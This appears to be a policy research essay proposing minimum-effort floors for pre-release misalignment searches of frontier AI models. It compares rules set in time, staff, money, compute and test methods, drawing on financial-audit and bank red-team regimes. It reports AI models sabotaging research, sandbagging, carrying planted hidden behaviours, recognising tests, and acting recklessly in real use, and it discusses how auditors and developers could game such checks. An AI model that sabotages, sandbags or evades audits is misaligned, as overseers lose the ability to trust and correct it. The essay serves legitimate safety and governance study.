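Skill is harder to measure because the studies rarely hold everything else constant. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues gave several AI models the same research records as human auditors, but only the humans could run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage, compared with 17% for the average human audit. It also scored higher at telling sabotaged research from honest research (73% against 59%), although the differences could be due to chance. If stronger models are better auditors, replacing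 an old auditing model could achieve more than running it for longer.

Some AI auditors identified sabotage that no human had noticed, and different auditors often found different problems. People may still be useful, though. In the saboteur game, the best result came from combining thousands of automated conversations with a person who knew which ones to read.

### Are planted faults like real ones?

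The main objection to these experiments is that planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models and found that the training left clear signs in their internal activity. A fault that emerged gradually during months of varied training might leave no such signs, so auditors who find planted faults could still miss real ones.

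Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be too easy to audit for this reason. They therefore train the same behaviour in several ways and see which tools work across all of them. The large differences they found support this approach, though all four training combinations are still deliberate and fairly narrow. Anthropic similarly noted about its first game that a real model probably won't have a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with it.

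The adapter study offers a partial test. When the researchers planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the behaviour was already in the original model, and so was present throughout the adapter's training, the model described it in only 8% to 10%. Faults in a new frontier model are more likely to be of the second kind.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find, because crude training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe models trained to answer only yes or no, which give no reasons when an auditor asks. Across 19 test models from another collection, an interpretability tool worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. The researchers recommend checking that a test model still has its general knowledge and that it converses normally and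 reasons naturally. They also suggest blending it with the original model to undo some of the damage.

Even careful researchers can produce defective test models. In AuditBench, a data error caused some models to invent replies from the user, so Sheshadri and colleagues retrained them and repeated the experiments. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench and found that only seven showed their planted behaviour strongly enough to meet criteria fixed in advance. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed a behaviour that was only weakly present.

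A deliberate attempt to fool auditors can also be a harder test than real misalignment. Taylor's red team trained its models directly to underperform, which fits the case of a malicious developer. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that came to sandbag by accident might reason openly about it, which would make it easier to catch, or adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder. Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from its detection rate.

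The auditors' expectations are artificial too. Every AuditBench model has a fault, so the agent is always right to assume there is something to find. In the research-sabotage study, auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. If only 1% of real research were sabotaged and the auditors performed equally well, about 98 of every 100 records they flagged would not have been sabotaged. A team facing so many false alarms might start to dismiss real sabotage.

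Faults that nobody planted provide another check. For example, Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview missed reckless behaviour that staff later encountered at work. Other developers could count such misses in their own searches, but the counts would include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so a detection rate based on them would be too high.

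## Should a floor be set in time, staff, money, compute or methods?

A floor should probably combine a list of required methods with a minimum amount of work, because no single unit measures both how widely and how hard a developer searches. The methods determine the largest share of misalignment that the search could ever find. Time, staff, money and compute affect how close the search gets to that limit.

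| Unit | How a rule might read | What it secures | A poor search that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Testers have the model for at least 20 business days before release | Room to follow up odd results | Two people have the model and barely use it |
| Staff | Qualified experts spend at least 500 hours searching | Human judgement | Experts read transcripts at random |
| Money | The developer spends at least $1 million on the search | All resources in one figure | The developer charges general costs to the search |
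| Compute | The search uses at least 0.1% as much compute as training did | Samples large enough to show rare behaviour | Testers run near-copies of one scenario |
| Methods | The search includes eight listed kinds of test | Fewer shared blind spots | Testers run each test briefly, once |

### Time

Companies can understand and plan around a time rule, such as the EU code's example of 20 business days. A larger budget also can't fully replace time. A company can run 10,000 tests in parallel overnight, but a tester who gets a strange result still has to think of an explanation, design another test and debug it.

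How much testers achieve in that time depends on what they can see and do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines time, access and methods in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much confidence an outside audit of a frontier AI company can provide. AAL-2 includes grey-box access, which means a partial view of a model's internal workings.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
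|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of the model; some private information | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; key staff interviews | Achievable immediately |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; safety documents; wider staff interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for sandbagging | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
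| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; interpretability research; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; full access for several audit teams | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

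Time alone doesn't move an audit up this scale. If auditors could query a model for three months but see almost nothing else, their audit would still be at AAL-1.

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, but the auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they can also catch sloppy practice and selective reporting. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even if a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty.

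The scale therefore mainly measures how far auditors must trust the company. In a misalignment search, the model may also be deceptive and could fool an honest company. The hardware checks at AAL-4 might prove which models a company had trained without revealing what those models tend to do. The sandbagging checks at AAL-2 and the interpretability research at AAL-3 are more relevant to misalignment.

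Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 would be a weak floor for misalignment. The proposal covers systems that pursue the wrong goal, but the tests it describes at AAL-1 mostly measure capabilities such as hacking and manipulation, so an auditor could run them and learn little about the model's tendencies.

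Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time and access as separate dimensions. They designed their three access levels for tests of what a model can do, and they believe the levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
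|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal, such as the topics covered in safety training | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each output | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box, including full access to internal activity | Comprehensive, such as the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

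The time frames barely differ. Charnock and colleagues base AL2 on the best current practice, and they found no sign that any frontier company had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. They say evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on existing tools and usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

Deeper access can partly compensate for a short evaluation period. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible output needs fewer samples to estimate how often the model will misbehave. Extra time is a poor substitute for access, however, because backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) are very hard to find with black-box queries. Another month of such queries might achieve little.

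These access levels would need some changes for a misalignment search. To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators often test a version without safety training. That version may have quite different tendencies from the one customers will use, so a misalignment search also needs the release version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release. A time rule could deal with this by requiring testers to spend, for example, at least 10 of those days on a version that the developer doesn't train further.

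### Staff

Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays constant, so more days mean more expert hours. But a company required only to search for a set time could assign two people where it would otherwise have assigned ten. A minimum set in person-hours would prevent this.

An expert hour is hard to define when AI agents do much of the searching. In the audit of planted saboteurs, Bowman took two hours to classify five models using about 2,100 transcripts that an automated auditor had generated and scored. Reading all of them at five minutes each would have taken him 175 hours. His more efficient search would have violated a rule requiring 175 expert hours, which an auditor could easily have met by reading slowly.

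Counting the agents' hours as well would make the rule almost meaningless, because a developer could run 1,000 agents for half an hour and report 500 hours of searching. It would be better to count only human hours, and only for work where people seem to add something, such as designing new scenarios, following up leads and reading suspicious transcripts, as Bowman did.

Such a rule would need regular revision. In the study of sabotaged research, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified more of the sabotage than the average human auditor. AI models are also starting to review the search as a whole, and one of Anthropic's system cards includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. If AI judgement continues to improve, 500 human hours might one day contribute less to finding misalignment than a better auditing model.

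The rule would also have to cover how preparation time is counted. If a team spends 500 hours building an auditing tool and uses it on five models, the developer might count those hours five times and report 2,500. Counting them once would be fairer, but the later models would then have few recorded hours even if the tool searched them well. So a staff minimum should probably cover only work done on the model in question and leave tools to a separate rule about methods.

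Finally, someone has to decide who counts as an expert. The EU code suggests a PhD or three years of relevant work, but a person with either might never have audited a model. Independence matters too, and many people with the right experience own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly. They suggest that people who recently left a company could still do narrow technical work on its audit under someone else's direction.

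### Money

A minimum spend lets each developer choose its own mix of people, computing power and outside help. It also combines them in one figure, which the other units can't do.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to the funding for AI capabilities.

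The proposal concerns safety research in general, so it wouldn't guarantee any particular search for misalignment. Only one of the nine areas it lists is the evaluation of alignment, and a company could spend the whole third on the other eight, which include robustness, reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks. Even in the alignment area, the stated need is for better methods of assessing models, so a company could fund that research without thoroughly testing its next release.

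The sums are also much larger than the cost of an audit. A company with a research budget of $9 billion would owe $3 billion under the proposal. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Even $5 million a year would be less than 0.2% of $3 billion. These estimates are very uncertain and exclude a developer's internal search, but they suggest that a general safety budget could look generous and still include very little auditing.

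A floor set as a share of a budget also requires a definition of safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer, but it also makes it easier to sell. A company could probably get part of the way to one-third by relabelling work it already does as safety work.

A fixed sum for the search avoids that problem, but the amount a developer counts as spending depends on how it prices its own compute. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 hours of chip time from its own data centre. The search costs $200,000 if the developer values each hour at its cost of $2, but $1 million if it uses a customer price of $10.

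Money may work better as a minimum fee for outside evaluators, because they are paid for their work. But an evaluator that hopes for repeat business may hesitate to report bad news. Brundage and colleagues want research into payment models that make evaluators less dependent on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from somebody other than the audited company. For example, a regulator could collect a fee for each frontier release and use it to hire the evaluators.

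### Compute

A compute floor has a clear purpose in a misalignment search because much of the work is running the model many times, and finding rare behaviour takes many samples.

The most prominent promise of compute shows how loosely a company can define such a commitment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The research programme included automated searches for bad behaviour and tests on deliberately misaligned models, but it didn't commit OpenAI to search any particular release.

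Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

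In a later *New Yorker* investigation, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it was keeping better hardware for work that made money. According to the investigation, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told one of the team's leaders that the commitment had never been realistic.

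These accounts suggest that OpenAI fell far short of the pledge as most readers would have understood it. The size of the shortfall is hard to determine because OpenAI did not make clear the pledge's base, its period or what counted toward it.

The base was the compute "secured to date", which may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It was also fixed in July 2023, and the company kept growing after that. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. Electrical power is a rough measure of compute, but these figures show how quickly a fixed amount shrinks as a share of the total.

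The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The table uses the 2023 capacity as a stand-in for the compute OpenAI had secured.

| Reading of the pledge | Capacity set aside | Share of 2024 capacity | Share of 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
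| 5% of the 2023 base each year | 0.01 GW | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 base each year | 0.04 GW | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 0.12 GW, then 0.38 GW | 20% | 20% |

A team with between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 would have received roughly what the company promised under the least generous of these readings, but a tenth or less of what it promised under the most generous. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could have shown before 2027 that it had broken its promise.

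It was also unclear which work counted. OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team's share doesn't show how much the company used in total. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models safer, but didn't say how to classify work that served both purposes.

A compute floor for a misalignment search could avoid most of these problems if it were set relative to the model's training compute. That amount is fixed once training ends, it grows with the size of the model, and developers already need to know it for the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The rule could count only compute used before release to run the model under test and the AI systems that audit or grade it.

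A floor set at even a small percentage of training compute could allow a large search. Suppose a developer used 10^26 operations to train a model that uses 200 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token it writes. By a common approximation, each token takes two operations per parameter, so a transcript of 50,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. If an auditing model and a grading model each use the same amount, the total is 6 × 10^16 operations per transcript. A floor of 0.1% of training compute would allow about 1.7 million transcripts.

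By the rule of three, about 1.5 million transcripts would give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.0002% of them, provided the transcripts were independent and resembled real use. The same number of near-copies of a few scenarios would use as much compute but reveal far less. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues say that safety research in general needs dedicated research and engineering as well as computing power.

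### Methods

A method list addresses this lack of variety. It also doesn't weaken as AI agents become faster or chips become cheaper. The sample list below is based on the kinds of test in Anthropic's system cards, and compares them with the 24-hour check that Claude Mythos Preview underwent before internal use.

| Kind of test | Possible minimum | Part of the 24-hour check? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | 1,000 scenarios, a third of them new | Yes |
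| Audit with awareness of testing suppressed | 200 of the same scenarios | Yes |
| Review of behaviour in training | A random sample from every stage | Yes |
| Replay of real work | Four weeks of varied tasks | Yes, one week |
| Expert red-teaming | Three independent investigators | Yes |
| Checks for sandbagging | Every major capability test | Yes |
| Long sessions in realistic software | 500 sessions of several hours | Only poorly |
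| Monitored pilot use | Several weeks, with full logs | No |

The check included six of the eight kinds of test in some form, so it would have satisfied a rule that only named those six, yet it missed the most worrying behaviour. The minimum amounts might have helped, since four weeks of replayed work would have covered more situations than one week. But Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour in actual use, and the two parts of the check that most resembled actual use were the weakest.

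This comparison makes the list look a little better than it is, because anyone drafting it now knows what the check missed and can add the right tests. The next model may fail in a way that none of the eight would reveal. Part of the list should therefore stay open, for example by requiring one kind of test that the developer has never used. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and criteria, so outside testers could choose this test.

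The list also can't apply in full at every stage. A monitored pilot requires staff to use the model, so completing one can't be a condition for letting them start using it. The other seven tests could be required before any internal use, and the pilot only before public release.

Requiring specific tools is risky. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded less often with honesty steering than with ordinary chat, so a regulator that had required honesty steering because of its name might have made searches worse. The rule should specify what each test must examine and let testers choose the tool.

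### A combined floor for a hypothetical model

The following example floor uses invented numbers that no regulator or company has proposed. It gives each model up to two points for capability and up to two for autonomy, and requires more searching as the total rises.

For capability, a model scores 0 if it is clearly weaker than one the developer has already searched fully, 1 if it is about as capable, and 2 if it is more capable. For autonomy, it scores 0 if it only answers questions in a chat, 1 if it uses tools but a person approves each important step, and 2 if it can work for hours on live systems without approval. If s is the total score, the floor requires

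- 10 + 5s business days of testing;
- 50 × 2^s expert hours;
- 20,000 × 2^s transcripts;
- reserved compute equal to 0.01% × 2^s of the amount used in training.

Suppose a developer has built Model H, its most capable model so far, to write and run code on customers' servers overnight. Model H scores 4. The table compares it with a weak chat model that scores 0 and an assistant that scores 2, one point each for capability and autonomy.

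| Requirement | Chat model | Assistant | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing period | 10 business days | 20 business days | 30 business days |
| Expert hours | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Transcripts | 20,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Reserved compute, as a share of training | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| Kinds of test from the list | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Monitored pilot | None | 15 business days | 30 business days |
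| Minimum access for outside testers | AL1 | AL2 | AL2 |

The chat model can skip long sessions and the pilot because it can't take actions on its own. Model H gets a six-week pilot, about as long as Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its limited release. Under the floor, outside testers get grey-box access to Model H and the developer's own team gets white-box access. Charnock and colleagues consider grey-box access clearly feasible for companies to provide.

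Setting the floor in several units limits some of the loopholes each would leave on its own. A developer can't leave Model H with two people for 30 days, because 800 hours of work at eight hours a day would take at least four people. It can't use all the compute on one kind of test, because the list has eight kinds. On the earlier assumptions about size and cost, 320,000 transcripts would use about 0.02% of training compute, leaving roughly seven-eighths of the reserve for longer sessions and repeated tests. The developer would also have to provide chips as good as those it used for training. The floor sets no minimum spend, because the other requirements already cost money and a spending minimum would mainly add arguments about prices.

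The figures for Mythos Preview give some idea of what this floor might find. If a behaviour occurred in 0.01% of transcripts, 320,000 transcripts would contain about 32 examples. If it occurred in 0.0002%, there would be only a 47% chance that they contained an example. The pilot might improve those odds, because real work produces situations that testers wouldn't think of.

More expert hours would probably add less than a new kind of test. If a team finds half of what its methods can detect every 100 hours, as in the earlier example, it will have found 99.6% of it after 800. A regulator that wanted a stricter floor for Model H would do better to require a ninth kind of test than another 800 hours. If the team works ten times more slowly, however, it will find only 43% in 800 hours, and the extra hours would be well worth requiring.

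A developer could also exploit the scoring by describing Model H as a chat assistant, which would cut its score from 4 to 2 and remove 600 expert hours from the required search. To prevent this, the floor would have to base the score on the most autonomy the product allows. A model sold through an API would usually score 2 for autonomy, since customers could turn it into an agent whatever the developer intended.

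## Would an effort floor become box-ticking?

An effort floor would probably become box-ticking for some developers, especially if it counted only hours, days or transcripts. A minimum may still be worth having. When South Korea set minimum hours for company audits, auditors spent more time on them, and some evidence suggests audits improved. EU rules on simulated attacks against banks combine a minimum length with safeguards that a misalignment rule could copy. A regulator could also require searchers to find misalignment that someone else has planted. Developers could game that test too, so it would work better alongside an effort floor than instead of one.

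### What could go wrong

Box-ticking means doing the work that counts toward a requirement without serving the requirement's purpose. Under an effort floor, a developer gets credit only for counted work. If the regulator counts transcripts, a tester who spends two days on one strange transcript adds less to the total than a colleague who generates 10,000 dull ones. The developer may then find less misalignment even though it does more searching.

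Developers may also stop searching once they reach the minimum. Suppose one developer would have searched for 200 hours and another for 1,400, but a 500-hour floor leads both to search for exactly 500. If their methods find half of the remaining misalignment every 100 hours, their average detection probability rises from 87% to 97%. If the methods need 800 hours to find half, the average falls from 43% to 35%, because the hours the more careful developer cut would still have been productive, whereas in the first case they would have found almost nothing.

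A floor can also keep outdated methods in use. A regulator might require a test in 2026 that models can recognise by 2028. Developers would still have to run it, using staff who could have been building a replacement. The EU code seems to have dropped numerical indicators partly because of worries like these.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a broader version of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book on the spread of auditing in Britain. He argued that auditors often can't judge the quality of the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has systems for controlling quality. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check, and people take comfort from a clean report that may reveal little about the work. Some organisations keep the audit separate from their actual work, as a developer would if a compliance office logged 800 hours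 of searching while the alignment researchers worked on something else. In other organisations the audit changes the work, as it would if researchers started choosing projects because they produce countable hours. That would be worse for safety, because it would weaken searching that the developer already did well. Power's argument is mostly interpretive, though, and doesn't estimate how often either happens.

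### Minimum audit hours in South Korea

South Korea changed its law on company audits in 2017, two years after a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. One suspected cause of poor audits was that auditors spent too little time on them. The Financial Services Commission's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017) announced standards for audit hours and "disadvantages" for companies and accounting firms that fell short. For example, the authorities may choose the auditor of a company that falls short.

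The accountants' professional institute published the standard hours in February 2019. *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* (2022) explains that the institute sorted companies into 11 groups, mainly by size, complexity and whether they were listed on a stock market. It exempted the smallest companies and phased the rule in for the rest, except the largest. To soften the change, it capped the first year's standard at 30% above the hours spent on the company's previous audit, or 50% for the largest companies.

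According to Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*, a study by the Korean Accounting Association found that the average audit took 34% longer in 2019–2021 than in 2014–2018, up from 1,527 hours to 2,050. Fees seem to have risen much faster. Asia Business Daily also reports that listed companies paid 128% more in total for audits in 2022 than in 2018, while their assets grew by 27.6%. These figures cover different companies and years, and the same reform brought in audits of internal controls and compulsory changes of auditor. But some of the extra money probably went to higher hourly rates. An effort floor for misalignment searches could also raise rates if every developer suddenly needed the same few experts.

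The evidence on quality is weaker. The 2022 study measured quality by discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither cash flows nor ordinary business factors explain. Large ones may mean managers have adjusted the figures. Their average size was 7.7% of assets over the two years studied, and the study estimates that it fell by 1.1 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, after allowing for differences such as company size and debt. But the study had no comparison group outside the reform, so it can't separate the effect of the hours rule from that of the other changes.

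The study also found that audit quality improved more where hours had risen more. But the researchers had first removed every company whose audit quality had got worse, including any where auditors had added hours and achieved nothing. Among the remaining companies, giving senior auditors a larger share of the hours made no clear difference. Spending a larger share on reviews during the year went with more improvement. Given how the researchers selected the sample, this only hints that it may be better to do some of a misalignment search during training than to leave it all to the last weeks.

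Even the Accounting Association's findings are in dispute. *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, another article in Asia Business Daily, describes what appears to be the same study as finding no clear improvement in quality. Critics quoted in the article object that auditors may have corrected more accounts either because they caught more fraud or because they had become more cautious. The same doubt would arise if developers reported more misalignment after an effort floor was introduced, because their testers might just be flagging more trivial faults.

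An earlier Korean scheme provides better evidence on whether a minimum becomes a maximum. From 2011 to 2014 the accountants' institute published average audit hours by industry and company size, with no penalties. *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* summarises a 2017 analysis by Shin and Jeong, which found that auditors moved closer to the average every year. Those who had been above it cut their hours, much as the objection predicts. But extra hours made no significant difference to accruals in that group, although they were associated with better accounts in the group below the average. The auditors may therefore have cut the hours that mattered least. The published figures were also averages, and a low minimum might lead fewer careful auditors to cut their hours.

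The 2019 rule limits such cuts by keeping a company's standard from falling below the hours of its previous audit. A similar rule for misalignment would stop a developer from searching for 1,400 hours one year and 500 the next. It would also discourage the developer from ever searching for 1,400 hours, because it would then have to do so every time.

An hour of accounts auditing is a fairly standard unit, though people argue about how to adjust it for skill. *The Effect of KICPA Audit Proficiency on Discretionary Accruals* (Kim and Lee, 2019) addresses that question. Auditors compare records with detailed accounting rules, and Korea could base its standards on the hours of thousands of similar audits. A misalignment regulator would have perhaps 5 to 15 developers to learn from, whose models change every few months. The people setting the hours may also have different interests. Korean accountants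 earn more when the standard rises, whereas AI developers pay for most misalignment searches themselves and would press for a low standard.

### Simulated attacks on banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain banks and other financial companies to have testers attack their live computer systems as real hackers would. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack so that testers have time to complete every phase and reach their targets.

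The twelve-week figure comes from TIBER, an earlier central-bank testing framework. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019) explain in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* that testers facing strong outer defences might spend all their time trying to get in, and learn nothing about whether the bank could spot an intruder already inside. The Dutch test phase therefore took twelve weeks, and the bank could give stuck testers a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network.

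A regulator could use the same reasoning to set a misalignment floor, adding up the time testers need to design scenarios, run them, follow up odd results and repeat the important tests on the final model, instead of picking a round number. Leg-ups would also be useful. For example, if testers want to know whether a model would misuse stolen passwords but it never finds any, they can leave some within its reach.

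The DORA rule sets more than a minimum length. A bank's test must include at least three attack scenarios, and no more than one may be speculative. An external testing team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The length must also suit the bank's size and complexity, so a large bank can't assume 12 weeks is enough. The attack ends only when four parties agree: the bank's small control team, the testers, the specialists who chose the threats, and the authority's test managers.

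The official view of success still sounds like box-ticking. Deutsche Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE* explains that nobody passes or fails a TIBER-EU test, which counts as successful if it "has been performed correctly". The Dutch central bank, DNB, issues a certificate that the test met the framework's requirements, so a bank can receive one even if its defences performed badly.

When the Dutch scheme began, people worried that banks would avoid daring tests if findings led to immediate action by supervisors. Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that the central bank therefore kept its testing team apart from its supervisors, although supervisors still saw a summary and each tested bank's repair plan. This separation gives banks less reason to avoid looking for problems. A misalignment rule can copy it only in part, because one purpose of finding misalignment before release is to hold back a dangerous model.

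Tests with a prescribed procedure can still find serious problems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports on 13 tests under a separate British scheme, in which attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times. Testers exploited weak passwords, unpatched systems and help desks that barely checked who was calling. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets. Yet the companies' self-assessed scores for gathering threat intelligence exceeded their own targets. Those scores covered a different part of security, but the contrast is a reason to value tests over self-assessment.

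The Bank of England doesn't compare long tests with short ones, so its results don't show that 12 weeks is better than six. DORA's tests are also too new to settle the question. The detailed rules appeared in June 2025, and a bank that uses all the time allowed can take more than a year to go from the authority's first notice to the final summary.

Bank testers also have a much clearer task. They agree in advance what information they will try to steal, so they know when they have succeeded, while misalignment testers may not know what they are looking for. The bank can keep its defenders unaware of the test so that they are no more alert than usual, but models increasingly suspect tests without being told. A bank also stays open during its 12 weeks of testing, whereas an AI developer may have to delay a product.

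### More choice, written reasons and regular revision

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that requiring companies to make and follow their own plans for managing a risk suits problems where companies differ a lot and a regulator can't easily measure the result. In food safety, for example, a company works out where its own production could go wrong and how to prevent it. Misalignment fits both conditions, so a regulator could set a minimum amount of searching and let searchers plan how to use it. But a company might write a poor plan or ignore the one it wrote, so the regulator needs enough expertise to notice either problem.

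Letting searchers choose their methods keeps an effort floor from locking in outdated ones. Brundage and colleagues, who worry that AI audits could become "a checkbox exercise", favour giving auditors this freedom. Giving it to developers is riskier, because they might choose the tests their model is most likely to pass. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring one team to decide which faults to look for and another to search for them, much as DORA separates the people who choose the threats from those who carry out the attack.

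Requiring written reasons for stopping would make it harder to treat the minimum as enough. The search team could have to list the odd results it hadn't explained, the situations it hadn't tested and what its most recent new method had found. After the 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, such a list would ideally have included long working sessions. Companies would soon develop standard phrases, so the team should also have to report whether any member wanted to continue, and why. A regulator could later compare the reasons with faults that appeared after release. If a team had called long sessions low-risk and the model then misbehaved in them, the regulator could ask the team to explain its judgement.

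Regular revisions to the floor would help with outdated tests, but they would have to be frequent. Anthropic released four Mythos models between April and November 2026, so a floor that the regulator revised every April would have stayed the same for all four. DORA's 12-week minimum is written into an EU regulation, which is hard to change quickly. For misalignment, the law could impose the duty to meet the floor and leave the numbers and the list of tests to guidance.

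Some revisions could be automatic. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. A listed test could similarly stop counting towards the floor once models recognised it in more than, say, a fifth of runs. The developer would then have to replace it without waiting for the next review.

### Requiring searchers to find planted faults

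A detection floor addresses box-ticking more directly. It requires searchers to catch a stated share of planted faults, so a search that had no chance of finding anything would fail.

For example, suppose they must find 14 planted cases out of 14. If the search really had an 80% chance of finding each case, and the results were independent, the chance of finding all 14 would be

0.8^14 ≈ 0.044.

A search with an 80% detection probability would find all of 14 test cases only 4.4% of the time, and a search with a lower probability would do so even less often. Finding all 14 therefore supports a detection probability of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Thirteen cases wouldn't be quite enough, because a search at 80% would find all of them 5.5% of the time.

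If a model had a 10% chance of being misaligned, a clean result from a search that detects exactly 80% of misaligned models would reduce that chance to 2.2%.

The weakness of requiring a perfect score is that good searches often fail. One that finds 95% of planted cases would find all 14 only about half the time. A regulator can allow some misses and keep the same standard of proof by using more cases:

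| Planted cases | Misses allowed | A 90% search passes | A 95% search passes | A 99% search passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% | 70% | 98% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% | 81% | Over 99% |

The 80% is also an average over the kinds of fault in the test. Suppose a search always finds ordinary faults but never finds sandbagging, and each planted case has a one-in-ten chance of involving sandbagging. There is a 23% chance that none of the 14 cases involves it and the search gets a perfect score. Proving 80% detection separately for five kinds of fault would take 70 cases.

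These numbers mean a detection floor would take a lot of expert time. If Model H, the coding agent in the earlier example, needed 800 expert hours of searching, then searching 14 planted models the same way would take another 11,200. A regulator could reduce the hours by scoring a developer's methods once or twice a year instead of before every release, or by using a shortened search. Hiding several faults in one model would also save time, though the faults might interfere with each other or make the model look suspicious.

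### Who plants the faults, and how developers could cheat

Whoever plants the faults needs permission to train the developer's model, which few outsiders have. The developer's own staff have it and know the model well, but they may want their colleagues to pass the test. As a compromise, an outside body could write descriptions of faults and choose among them at random, and a small, separate team at the developer could train them into the model.

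Before the search, that team would send the regulator a sealed description of each fault, so that nobody could change the answers later. Searchers would receive the planted models under neutral names, mixed with clean ones, and wouldn't know how many had faults. Without the clean models, a searcher who called every model misaligned would be credited with finding all 14. Searchers would also have to name the fault within a limited number of guesses.

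Training records are harder to keep secret, because reviewing them is one of the best ways to find a planted fault and withholding them would make the test unfairly difficult. The planting team would have to hide its examples among the ordinary training data, where searchers could look for them.

A developer could still tune its search to the test. It might train a tool on hundreds of models with planted faults, or look for the traces that narrow training leaves inside a model, which natural faults may not leave. The planting team could give the clean models equally narrow but harmless training, so that a search for these traces would flag them too. It could also vary its training methods and retire each case after use.

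Retiring cases after each test would let searchers learn from their mistakes. Under DORA, testers and the bank's defenders review the attack together within 10 weeks of its end. A similar meeting after a planted-fault test would show searchers what they had missed, but the next test would need new cases.

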